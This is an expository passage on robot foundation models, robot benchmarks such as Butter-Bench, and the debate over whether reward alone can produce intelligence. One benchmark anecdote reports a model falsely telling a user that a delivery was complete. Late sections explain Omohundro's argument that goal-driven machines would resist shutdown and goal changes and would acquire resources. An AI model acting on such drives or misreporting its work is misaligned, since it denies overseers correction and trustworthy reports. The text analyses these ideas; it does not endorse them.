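Here t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. The network receives x, t, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movement. To produce a new movement, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. Suppose the correct movement is 4 centimetres to the right and the noise starts 2 centimetres to the left, at −2. The direction is 4 − (−2) = 6, and ten steps of 0.6 lead from −2 to 4. The program does this for all the joints and many future moments at once.

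*GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that learns from robot recordings and from images and text at the same time. The recordings train the whole network by flow matching, while the images and text train only the vision-language part by next-token prediction. Training reduces the sum of the two errors. *LAP* (2026) avoids the mismatch between words and motor commands by describing robot movements in ordinary language.

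### What reading contributes to movement

In the best-known test of RT-2, described in Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, researchers presented the robot with a can of Coca-Cola and photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, then told it to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data, so the model must have learned her name and face from the web. The web data only helped it identify the target, however, since robot recordings can teach a model to carry a can to a chosen spot.

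Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, tested how much web data contributed to a model for a mobile household robot. In the experiments of *π0.5* (2025), versions trained with and without web data attempted four tasks in mock homes, ten times each. The difference between them was not statistically significant, though with so few trials only a large difference would have been. The version without web data did significantly worse when an instruction involved a kind of object that was missing from the robot data. By contrast, data from other robots and other places was important for performance in unseen homes, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Web data apparently helped the robot identify the right object more than it helped with movement.

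Later studies report similar results. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) found that adding data from other robots and varied images with text improved robots' performance on unseen tasks and their ability to follow instructions, but did not change their performance on familiar tasks. *CoT-WAM* (2026) reports that removing the text part of one training stage lowered the success rate by 0.55 percentage points on a standard set of simulated tasks and by 1.90 points on a more varied set.

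Physical Intelligence makes a bolder claim for π0.7, its April 2026 model. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 joins a language model with four billion weights to a network of 860 million that generates the motions, and the company sees early signs that it can recombine skills. In a post quoted in ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with 'Untrained' Skills*, the company says the model can fold shirts with a new robot for which it had no shirt-folding data. If the model had such data from other robots, this would be transfer from one body to another and would owe little to training on text.

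Robot models do worse in independent tests. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 30 of them on 42 simulated tasks. Some had open-ended instructions, which a robot has to interpret because they match nothing in its training. The best model completed 1.67 percent of attempts at these tasks, while people steering the same simulated robot completed about 80 percent. A model can evidently have a lot of knowledge from the web and still fail to turn it into the right movement.

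### What movement contributes to reasoning

There is much less evidence that learning to control a robot improves a language model's handling of text, and the best-known result is a loss. In 2023 Google made PaLM-E by further training language models of several sizes on images, text and robot data. On tests of generating text, the version with 12 billion weights scored 87 percent lower than the language model it came from, and even the version with 562 billion scored 4 percent lower. A large network apparently has enough capacity to learn about robots without overwriting much of what it had learned before. Most of the added data was ordinary images and text, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the robot data.

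Robot developers have since worked to protect what their models learned from the web. *GR-3 Technical Report* gives this as one reason for mixing web data into the training, and Physical Intelligence advertises a method from May 2025 partly by saying that it maintains "internet-scale knowledge". These efforts suggest that training on robot data does not reliably make models better at everything else.

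An exercise in LAP suggests how training on robot movements might improve a language model's reasoning outside robotics. The model saw two consecutive images and had to describe the movement between them. This made it more accurate at controlling two kinds of robot and quicker to learn new tasks. To test for a wider benefit, researchers could train one copy of a language model with the correct movements and another with incorrect ones, then compare them on spatial puzzles, physics questions and arithmetic that don't involve robots.

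### A robot that had to pass the butter

A robot that fails to deliver a cup may have planned badly or dropped it. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) ruled out dropping by using a robot without arms. The team, from Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a base from iRobot, the company Brooks helped to found. The model could drive, turn, take photographs, look at a map, travel to a point on it and exchange messages with people. Ordinary navigation software steered the robot around obstacles.

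The job was to bring someone butter. Each model attempted the whole delivery and five parts of it, and did each of these five times. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the building beforehand did the same tasks through a web page with the same tools.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best score by any model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the entrance and find the packages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
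| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach a distant room in drives of at most four metres | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average success rate among the models, 40 percent, compared with 95 percent for people. It succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts, one more than Claude Opus 4.1.

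The failures had little to do with steering skill. Models planned straight routes to the target that went through walls. The researchers attributed Claude's 60 percent on the four-metre task mostly to luck, because repeated failed attempts let the robot drift around the corner. When Claude tried to get a better view of a bag, it turned too far, overcorrected, said it was lost and gave up. Grok 4 told a user that the butter had arrived and left for its charger six seconds later. One model headed down a flight of stairs until the researchers told it that it had wheels.

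Some of these failures show poor manners as much as poor intelligence, and people also forgot to wait in a third of their attempts. Getting lost and planning routes through walls are harder to excuse. A person who had never seen the building could find the way with the same map, so neither the motors nor a lack of recorded arm movements can explain why the models could not.

The test also included Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained to reason about a robot's surroundings. In the Gemini Robotics 1.5 system, this model plans and a vision-language-action model carries out the plan. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 27 percent, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training does little to improve practical intelligence. However, the model responds about as fast as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may have been built on a weaker model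 than Pro.

### General models at the controls

The language models in Butter-Bench could choose where a robot went but couldn't control how a hand moved. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do both to some extent. Understanding Robots reports that it specifies gripper positions directly, without a lower-level robot model, and that it briefly topped the RoboDojo ranking. It pauses for seconds at a time to think, which is too slow for most jobs. Researchers who spoke to the publication disagreed about whether such models will replace specialised ones.

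According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra did very well on tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but badly on tasks that need precision, such as putting tubes into a rack. Specialised robot models were better at precision but could not cope with variations in meaning. Another model might have come first if the test had included a couple more precision tasks.

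Nguyen and colleagues compared general models with robot models on real robots between September and October 2026. Evaluators made up tasks from whatever was at hand and ran two models on each without knowing which was which. In 901 contests between a general model and a robot model, the general model got further in 394, the robot model in 265, and the rest were ties. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra completed 12 and 11 percentage points more of the task than the robot models, while Grok 4.7 completed 7.5 points less. The general models' results are impressive for models sold mainly for computer work, although outsiders can't tell how much robot data their training included. But no model of either kind completed more than 13 percent of attempts in any of six categories of task. Success fell from 31 percent on the easiest tasks to 0.4 percent on the hardest.

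In a simulated test from November 2026, general language models could navigate but struggled to handle objects. Nine models wrote code to direct a virtual humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). All nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. They got boxes onto a shelf only by squeezing them between the robot's palms, without closing the fingers. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts overall.

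Layering can hide this weakness. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech in which Astra directs a real humanoid by choosing among five ready-made skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, while a laptop calculates how the arm moves. In a kitchen absent from its training data, the robot threw away spoiled milk and found someone's pills in a drawer. It first built a digital copy of the room to keep track of things out of sight, the kind of central model that Brooks had removed from his robots. The researchers have shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and they acknowledge that the robot stands still while it waits for Astra to respond.

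### What the remaining gap consists of

These results could mean that language models lack a part of intelligence that animals have, as Moravec's paradox might suggest, or only that they lack recordings of movement and decent robot hands. The evidence lets us examine each possible cause separately.

Poor hardware only partly explains why models fail at robot tasks. Chen and colleagues also ran 18 tasks on three real two-armed robots. The best model, π0.5, completed 12.8 percent of its attempts, while expert operators who steered the same robots completed all of theirs. The arms and grippers were therefore good enough for the tasks, and so were the cameras if the operators saw no more than the models did. In RoboColosseum, no model completed a single task with the humanoid, but its body was good enough for people to record 100 demonstrations of each task by remote control. Hardware still limits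 how long a robot can work. For example, HomeBody's finger motors overheat.

The software that connects a model to a robot receives little attention but can greatly affect performance. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms and succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. With new control software that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10, and the typical time fell from about 17 minutes to 4. Comparisons of intelligence that ignore this software can be off by a factor of two.

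The main evidence that scarce data holds robot models back is that they improve when they get more. Nguyen and colleagues trained five models on 100 demonstrations of each task, which people had recorded at the test location. π0.5 then completed 84 percent of attempts with one kind of arm and 94 percent with a pair of arms. These tasks differed from the made-up ones, so the rise from under 13 percent is only a rough measure, but it shows that the network can learn such movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that the makers of another model, LingBot-VLA, saw steady gains as they increased its robot data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

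Yet 20,000 hours is more than a four-year-old has been awake. A child of four can open drawers and stack cups in unfamiliar houses without 100 demonstrations in each. By Chollet's measure, which is based on learning efficiency, needing so many demonstrations counts as a shortage of intelligence. The comparison is unfair to the robot because evolution prepared the child's body and brain for moving. It may also be unfair because the child spends those hours trying things herself, while most robot models copy recordings of movements that someone else controlled, which puts them in the position of the kittens that rode in the basket.

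The mistakes fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues saw models fail to line up a key with a lock, then turn and push as if inserting it anyway. A model trained only on good demonstrations gets few examples of what to do after an error. π0.5's average score on one group of simulated tasks also fell by 72 percent when the researchers changed the background, lighting and clutter. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), robot models' performance usually drops most when the camera or the starting positions change. It looks as if the models have memorised paths through familiar scenes. Physical Intelligence already trains some models on their own attempts, using reinforcement learning, so the problem may be how developers have used the data more than how much they have.

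The evidence favours a shortage of suitable experience as the explanation for poor manual skill, since general models can now plan many tasks that they can't carry out. It is less clear whether this also explains poor judgement. The wheeled robot in Butter-Bench needed no manual skill, yet the models of 2025 still did badly. Full marks in a simulated warehouse suggest that navigation has improved, but each model had five practice runs at every task, and the test included no users who wander off.

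A few results would separate the two readings:

- Newer models could repeat Butter-Bench with the same robot and tools. If they matched people there but still couldn't load a dishwasher, the remaining gap would be one of movement. If they still got lost or failed to notice an absent user, more recordings of arms would be unlikely to help.
- Developers could keep adding robot data while testing only in new homes. Steady progress towards the operators' 100 percent would favour the data explanation. A plateau far below it, with the same robots, would suggest that the method of learning lacks something.
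- People who had never steered a robot could try it with only the model's camera images and only as many commands as the model gets. The operators in RoboDojo had over 1,500 hours of practice each, so their score shows what the robots can do and not how fast a person learns to use them. If beginners needed five attempts where a model needs 100 demonstrations, even after that model had trained on many other robots, it would be hard to blame the hardware or a lack of recordings.

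## Agents trained by reward

Most of the robot models described above learn by copying recorded movements. In reinforcement learning, a system instead receives rewards and has to find out which actions earn them. Some researchers think this method could produce general intelligence by itself if the environment is rich enough. Judging this claim first requires a clear idea of what it means for a machine to have a goal.

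### Training objectives, goals and drives

A training objective is the quantity that training increases, such as reward. A goal is what the trained system steers towards, which can differ from the objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The reward came from reaching the coin, but during training the agents could earn it just as well by heading right.

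A bodily drive such as hunger differs from a fixed reward because its strength depends on the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed a way to model this in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. In a simple version with one need,

reward = (target − level before)² − (target − level after)²

Suppose an animal's target is 10 units of energy, a meal supplies 2, and the reward is the drop in squared distance from the target. At a level of 4, the meal gives a reward of 36 − 16 = 20. At a level of 8 the reward is only 4, and at 10 it is −4, because the meal takes the animal past its target.

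A trained agent need not pursue its training objective, just as animals need not pursue what evolution selects for. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that evolution favours reproduction, but animals seek food, water, company and sex, and may have no concept of reproduction.

### The squirrel and the pebble collector

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) makes the boldest claim for reward, that every ability associated with intelligence can arise as a means of getting more of it. The main example is a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It may also have to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. Perception, memory and social skill don't need separate rewards, because they all help the squirrel get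 enough to eat.

Silver and colleagues claim that training an agent by reward also produces abilities that nobody asked for. Without this claim the hypothesis would be trivial, because it would mean only that a designer can get a behaviour, such as naming objects correctly, by rewarding it. They think the choice of reward hardly matters, and imagine an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. In a world like ours, it might end up studying tides, persuading people to help, inventing quarrying machines and founding a company.

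Silver and colleagues apply the same reasoning to general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's results over many environments, but Silver and colleagues think one environment is enough if it keeps presenting new problems. An animal that meets a new kind of tree, a drought and an injury during its life has to adapt to each of them, all within one environment.

Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that received no reward until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In Go it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier programmers had treated as separate problems and found hard to combine. The same method learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. They admit that these environments are far narrower than the natural world, and they offer no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need.

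Silver and Sutton turned the hypothesis into a research plan in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that models trained on human data can't go far beyond what people already know, and that future agents should learn from long streams of their own experience. Rewards should come from the measured results of an action, not from a person's opinion of it before its effects are seen. For example, a fitness assistant might be rewarded based on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, with the user's feedback adjusting how much each measurement counts.

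AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more while working with proof-checking software. Such software checks proofs quickly and without error. A person's fitness takes months to change and has many causes, so an agent rewarded for improving it would learn much more slowly.

### Whether one number can express several aims

Vamplew and colleagues accept that reward drives much of intelligence, but object to the assumption that it can be a single number. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst, pain and company, and a self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy and the risk of harm. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of such aims.

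A weighted sum can miss the best compromise. Suppose a delivery robot can work in three ways, each scored for speed and for safety:

| Way of working | Speed | Safety | Weighted sum, with weight w on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Crawling | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |

Most owners would choose the moderate robot. But whatever the weight, either the reckless or the crawling robot scores at least 5, so training on a weighted sum never selects the moderate one. The designer could solve this by rewarding the lower of the two scores, which is 4 for the moderate robot and 0 for the others. That reward is still a single number, so the example counts only against weighted sums. Some aims, such as a rule that safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties, cannot be captured by any single-number reward.

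According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a sum of rewards can express a goal only if the designer's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and one further axiom. A rule that always puts safety before speed breaks one of the standard axioms, because that axiom implies that a small enough risk to safety is worth taking for a large enough gain in speed.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that a reward that depends only on the current situation and action cannot express some tasks. Suppose a guard robot may circle a building in either direction but must never turn back. If both directions earn the maximum reward, then both moves are equally good at every point on the path, and the robot loses no reward by turning back. A reward that also depended on the previous move could penalise the turn.

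Brains appear to use several reward signals. The forum post *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of a songbird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the song needs a signal that rises as the song gets better. The part that decides whether to practise or look for food needs the opposite, because a bird that sings badly has more reason to practise. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that the human reward system involves serotonin and endorphins as well as dopamine, and concludes that one number can't match its complexity. The variety of chemicals is weaker evidence than the songbird, since several chemicals could serve one aim.

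The formula for hunger given earlier explains why food is worth more to a hungry animal, and it would still give one number with terms added for thirst and warmth. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that no single aim explains this. Their case is better as advice to designers, because an agent that learns about speed and safety separately can adjust quickly when its owner decides that safety matters more, whereas an agent that has learned only from the combined score has to learn again.

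None of this refutes the claim about the pebble collector, since a crude goal might still require great intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues concede that one number may be enough for knowledge, learning and imitation.

### How much the environment and the designer contribute

In *Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021), Herbert Roitblat replies that the hypothesis is circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success at achieving them, then it follows by definition that maximising reward takes intelligence. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) mocks such reasoning as "reductio ad lucrum", a reduction to profit.

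Roitblat's other, more damaging objection is that reward selects among the actions a learner already produces but does not create them. A mouse thrown into a cave will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however much it would gain from doing so. AlphaZero also relied on its designers, who gave it the rules, a way to represent the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching through them. It never had to learn that it was playing a game or that players take turns, and it could not have learned Monopoly.

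Silver and colleagues could answer that evolution produced the bat by selection alone. They also allow for innate knowledge, since a newborn gazelle has no time to learn about lions. But evolution had billions of years, and mutation supplied new variations. Their answer therefore supports the claim that reward can eventually lead to intelligence, but it does not settle whether an engineer can get there by choosing a reward and waiting.

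In the squirrel example, too, the forest explains the squirrel's skills more than its hunger does. A squirrel fed by hand in a cage has the same hunger but needs almost none of those skills. The hypothesis can be tested once someone specifies what an environment must contain, and DeepMind tried to build such an environment.

### XLand and its millions of games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates the games. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for every player and the other players' behaviour. The landscape contains ramps, floors of different colours and objects in four shapes and three colours. A goal consists of simple conditions, such as being near, holding or seeing something, or not doing so. Hide and seek needs only one condition per player,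 because the seeker has to see the hider and the hider has to avoid being seen.

Longer goals join conditions with "and" and "or". If each condition c is 1 when true and 0 when false, a goal with two options might give the reward

r = max[min(c₁, c₂), min(c₂, c₃, c₄)]

The player earns 1 point at every step when all the conditions in at least one option hold. If one option combines c₁, holding a purple sphere, with c₂, being near a yellow one, a player who does both earns the point whether or not c₃ and c₄ hold. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. The agent sees the scene from its own position and receives its goal in coded form, but it doesn't see its score or the other players' goals.

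Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. Before using a task, the program therefore had the agent and a player that moved at random each try it ten times. It kept the task only if it passed three tests:

- The agent rarely scored high, so it still had something to learn.
- The agent usually beat the random player, so it had made a start.
- The random player scored badly, so the task required some skill.

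The program also adjusted the thresholds for these tests during training. DeepMind trained five generations of agents, each of which began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The first two generations earned reward for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. This encouraged them to change things in the world, whereas an agent that had learned to avoid losing reward might stand still.

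According to DeepMind (2021), each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes, or 3.4 million tasks in all. Stooke and colleagues tested the agents on 11,746 tasks that they had kept out of training:

| Result on the test tasks | After two generations | After five generations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
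| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The scores are relative to the best play the researchers could estimate from a set of trained agents, so they can exceed 100 percent. The agent equals or beats its 10th percentile score in about nine-tenths of games, so the rise in that score means the agent became much better at its worst games. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that people could do, although one moment of success in 900 was enough to count. It also played capture the flag and hide and seek reasonably well without training on either. In unfamiliar situations, it often tried things out until it reached its goal, then stopped.

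### An agent that learns during the game

The XLand agent had to handle each new task with habits it had already learned. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes a successor called AdA that had to work out new rules as it played. In AdA's version of XLand, objects can react with each other. For instance, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The program can hide all or part of such a rule from AdA. With these rules, more than 10^40 tasks are possible.

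AdA played each training task up to six times in a row, with each attempt lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world returned to its starting state between attempts, but the agent kept its memory. It could use the first attempt to find out which objects react and then earn more in later ones, so training rewarded it for learning quickly. As in XLand, a program kept choosing tasks at the edge of what the agent could do. One method compared the agent's score with that of a player that did nothing, and another kept a store of tasks on which the agent's score seemed furthest below the best possible.

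After training AdA, the researchers froze its weights and gave it new tasks that people had designed. Within minutes it explored, found a solution and improved on it, about as fast as trained human players. All of this learning took place in its memory, so a system can learn from experience without changing its weights, at least for as long as its memory of the experience lasts.

### Variety of goals and strength of motive

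Both agents differed from AlphaZero in how many different things could earn them reward, and neither owed its range to a strong motive. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the total for every way of playing by ten, so the best way to play stays the same. The size of a reward matters only when the agent has to weigh it against something else, such as the small penalty for effort in Gupta and colleagues' evolved animals. In XLand, every satisfied goal earned one point per moment.

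Variety alone wasn't enough either. Stooke and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning failed on a fixed mix of tasks, even though the tasks came from the same enormous collection. The agents also needed tasks in a suitable order. AdA's adaptation depended on the size and complexity of the collection, the schedule and the kind of memory. Simple recurrent networks, which compress the past into one running summary, couldn't adapt in these tasks at all. The evidence favours variety of goals over strength of motive, but the more varied training also had harder tasks and better scheduling. To separate these effects, researchers could train some agents on a hundred games and others on a million, keeping the training time, the difficulty and the method of choosing the next game the same.

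The number of tasks is also a poor measure of how different they are. There are nearly 10^40 addition problems with two twenty-digit numbers, and one skill solves them all. XLand's tasks vary much more, but they share the same physics, controls and types of object, and an agent that masters them still can't read a sentence. These results support a limited form of the reward hypothesis, that one kind of reward can produce flexible behaviour across the range of problems in the environment.

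### From checkable answers to other tasks

Language models allow a different test, because developers can reward them for one kind of task and measure the effect on others. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had made from a text-trained model using only reinforcement learning. A program rewarded the model when its final answer to a mathematics problem was right or its code passed the tests. The program also rewarded it for setting out its reasoning in the required format, but nobody scored the reasoning itself.

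For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and training compares each answer's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing, so task difficulty matters here as much as in XLand.

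R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6 percent to over 70 percent. It began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches when one failed, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so. Silver and colleagues predict by-products of this kind. R1-Zero also mixed languages, which made its reasoning hard to read.

The finished model, R1, is weaker evidence that skills learned from a narrow reward transfer to other tasks, because DeepSeek also trained it on worked examples, on writing and factual questions, and with rewards for helpfulness. R1 did better than DeepSeek's earlier V3 on science questions and general knowledge, but the company acknowledged that it was worse at some things, including long conversations, role play and calling outside software.

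*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning, conversation and following instructions. Most models that had become better at mathematics showed little improvement elsewhere, and some got worse. The researchers then trained versions of the same model on mathematics alone. The version that learned from reward also improved on other tasks, while the one that learned to copy worked solutions often lost general abilities, and its internal representations changed much more.

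The method of training mattered as well as the subject. A model that learns from reward practises on answers it wrote itself, so training can strengthen useful habits while changing little else, whereas training it to copy other answers pulls it towards someone else's way of writing. This fits the difference between the kittens that walked and those that rode, though a language model starts reward training with far more prior knowledge than a kitten has.

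The models' prior knowledge limits what these results show about reward. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained by reward beat the original models with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems with many. In these experiments, reward had mostly made the models more likely to give solutions they could already produce, which is roughly what one would expect from Roitblat's argument. Reinforcement learning in general isn't limited in this way, since AlphaZero began with random play and went on to beat the best existing programs.

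Results from 2026 show wider transfer, but its source is harder to identify. In Nguyen and colleagues' contests, general models sold mainly for computer work won more often than they lost against specialised robot models, and GPT-6 Astra worked out most of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games. Both tests used finished commercial models, so neither can separate the effect of reward from that of text, images or robot data. A fair test would give copies of one text-trained model the same amount of reinforcement learning, some on mathematics alone and others on a mixture of tasks. If the copies trained on mathematics did as well as the others on new games and in new homes, variety in training tasks would matter less than XLand suggests.

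### Whether a system needs something at stake

None of the agents described so far is harmed when it fails. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose robots that could be harmed. Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, energy and chemistry within the limits it needs to survive. Man and Damasio suggest building robots that regulate their own condition. The robots would be made from soft materials full of sensors, so that a tear or a loss of power would register throughout the body. Such a robot would have its own reason to prefer some outcomes to others, and something like feelings to evaluate them with.

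A robot that has to protect itself could judge an unfamiliar object by what it does to the robot's body. This would remove one difficulty for designers, who now have to decide separately what each action is worth. Ma and Narayanan regard survival as just one difficult goal among others and see nothing special in it as a source of motivation. They broadly accept Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, provided the reward is grounded in real usefulness.

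Models trained only to predict text are a counterexample to the stronger claim that intelligent abilities require having something at stake. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had no body to maintain and no reward for good answers. Given a few examples, it could translate and answer questions, and it added three-digit numbers correctly about 80 percent of the time. Its training had an objective, to reduce prediction error, but its existence did not depend on the result.

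Defenders of bodily drives can reply that the model relied on writers who had needs and feelings, just as it relied on those writers' senses. But they would then be conceding that a system can acquire such abilities without needs of its own. Silver and colleagues have a better reply, which is that prediction offers no way to choose between actions. However, developers later gave the model a way to choose by rewarding good answers, and they did so without giving it anything to lose.

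Man and Damasio's proposal could still be right about robots if a vulnerable body makes learning safer or faster. Researchers could test this by giving two identical robots the same jobs. Both robots would receive a reward for finished work, but only one would receive an added reward for keeping its body in good condition. The researchers would then compare how quickly each robot learned a new job. If the robot with the added reward learned faster, that would show that a drive to maintain its body is useful, though not that the robot felt anything.

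### Orthogonality and basic drives

If a machine's goals need not come from a body, they might be almost anything. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent machine could therefore have making paperclips as its only final goal. Vamplew and colleagues see the pebble collector as a more cheerful version of this machine, since it too might use up everything in reach.

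Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is truly worth wanting, and would then want it. Bostrom's definition avoids the objection, because an agent could know every moral truth and still be unmoved by them. He admits exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals training will produce. The CoinRun agents show that a designer can't simply infer those goals from the reward.

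Legg and Hutter's measure fits awkwardly with the thesis. It scores agents by the reward they collect in each environment, so a very capable machine that cared only about paperclips would score badly, though it would be intelligent by Bostrom's definition. The measure reflects both an agent's ability to reach goals and its willingness to adopt whatever goal the environment sets.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different goals would lead to some of the same behaviour. A machine that plans to win at chess will win fewer games if someone switches it off, changes its goal or takes away its computing power. It therefore has reason to protect itself, keep its goal as it is, improve its own program and acquire resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives. A machine can have them if it has a goal and understands enough to see what would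 help achieve it. It doesn't need feelings such as hunger, or a built-in wish to survive.

His argument and the pebble example both depend on the fact that knowledge, tools and allies are useful for almost any purpose. This is why Silver and colleagues can say that the choice of reward hardly matters for intelligence, and why Vamplew and colleagues consider a single unlimited reward dangerous. The same fact also weakens the case for building vulnerable robots to give them a stake in what happens, since a capable planner with any long-term goal would already have a reason to keep itself running.

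Omohundro's conclusion depends on the machine having a lasting goal and planning for it. A system with a goal it can finish, such as collecting ten pebbles by noon, has much less to gain from extra resources. AlphaZero plans very well, but only over moves on a board, and its model of the world doesn't include an off switch. The same search for ways to win would give an agent a reason to protect itself only in an environment where it could understand and affect its own operation.

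## The argument that a trading system could be the first general intelligence

Some writers have argued that the first general intelligence could come from finance. The price of wheat depends on rainfall, wars, shipping costs and what other traders expect, so almost any fact about the world could help a trading program predict it. AlphaZero, by contrast, could master chess without any information about the world outside the board. A trading program's success is also easy to measure in money.

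A trading system might become general as its owners improve it. Trading profits might instead pay for a general intelligence that its developers want for other purposes, much as a Chinese hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early work. Or developers outside finance might build a general intelligence, and its first important use might be trading.

Each version of the argument needs different evidence. A trading system can become general only if practice at trading produces skills that work elsewhere. Trading can fund general intelligence if it makes enough money and the system's owners spend that money on AI research. Trading will be the first use of general intelligence only if it is the quickest way to profit from an AI that already exists. Large trading profits therefore support the claim about funding but do little to show that a trading program would learn to do anything else.

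### Tyler's driving problems

Tim Tyler's *Superintelligence*, the undated script of a video talk, defines a driving problem as the practical problem whose solution pays for and directs an invention's development. Inventions discovered by accident, such as penicillin, have no driving problem. People may later use an invention mainly for something other than its driving problem. In Tyler's examples, nuclear power came out of work on the atomic bomb, and the ancient Greeks developed water power to grind grain. Trading could therefore be the driving problem for a machine that later spends most of its time on other things.

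Tyler uses three clues to look for the driving problem of superintelligence. One is that the research will be expensive. He estimates that people with supercomputers will get the necessary hardware about ten years before people with desktop computers. This points to governments and large companies, particularly intelligence agencies, search companies and investment firms that trade on the stock market.

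Another clue is the speed of testing, because developers make faster progress when they can build, try out and change a machine quickly. Mechanical sensors and motors would slow this down. Tyler sees no good reason why an intelligent machine's sensors and actuators should extend very far into the physical world. They could reach only onto the internet, where the machine could work at the speed of its connection, or into an artificial world inside the computer, where it would not have to wait for a network. His example of such a world is the game of Go, and AlphaZero's games against itself show how well this can work.

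This advice is nearly the opposite of Brooks's, but the two address different problems. Tyler wants developers to avoid the real world because it is slow, while Brooks wanted robots to use it because it is complete and always up to date. An artificial world is faster because it leaves things out, but this limits what a program can learn. A Go program, for example, can learn only what follows from the rules of Go. A market is a compromise because a trading program receives everything as digital data, but the data depend on events all over the world.

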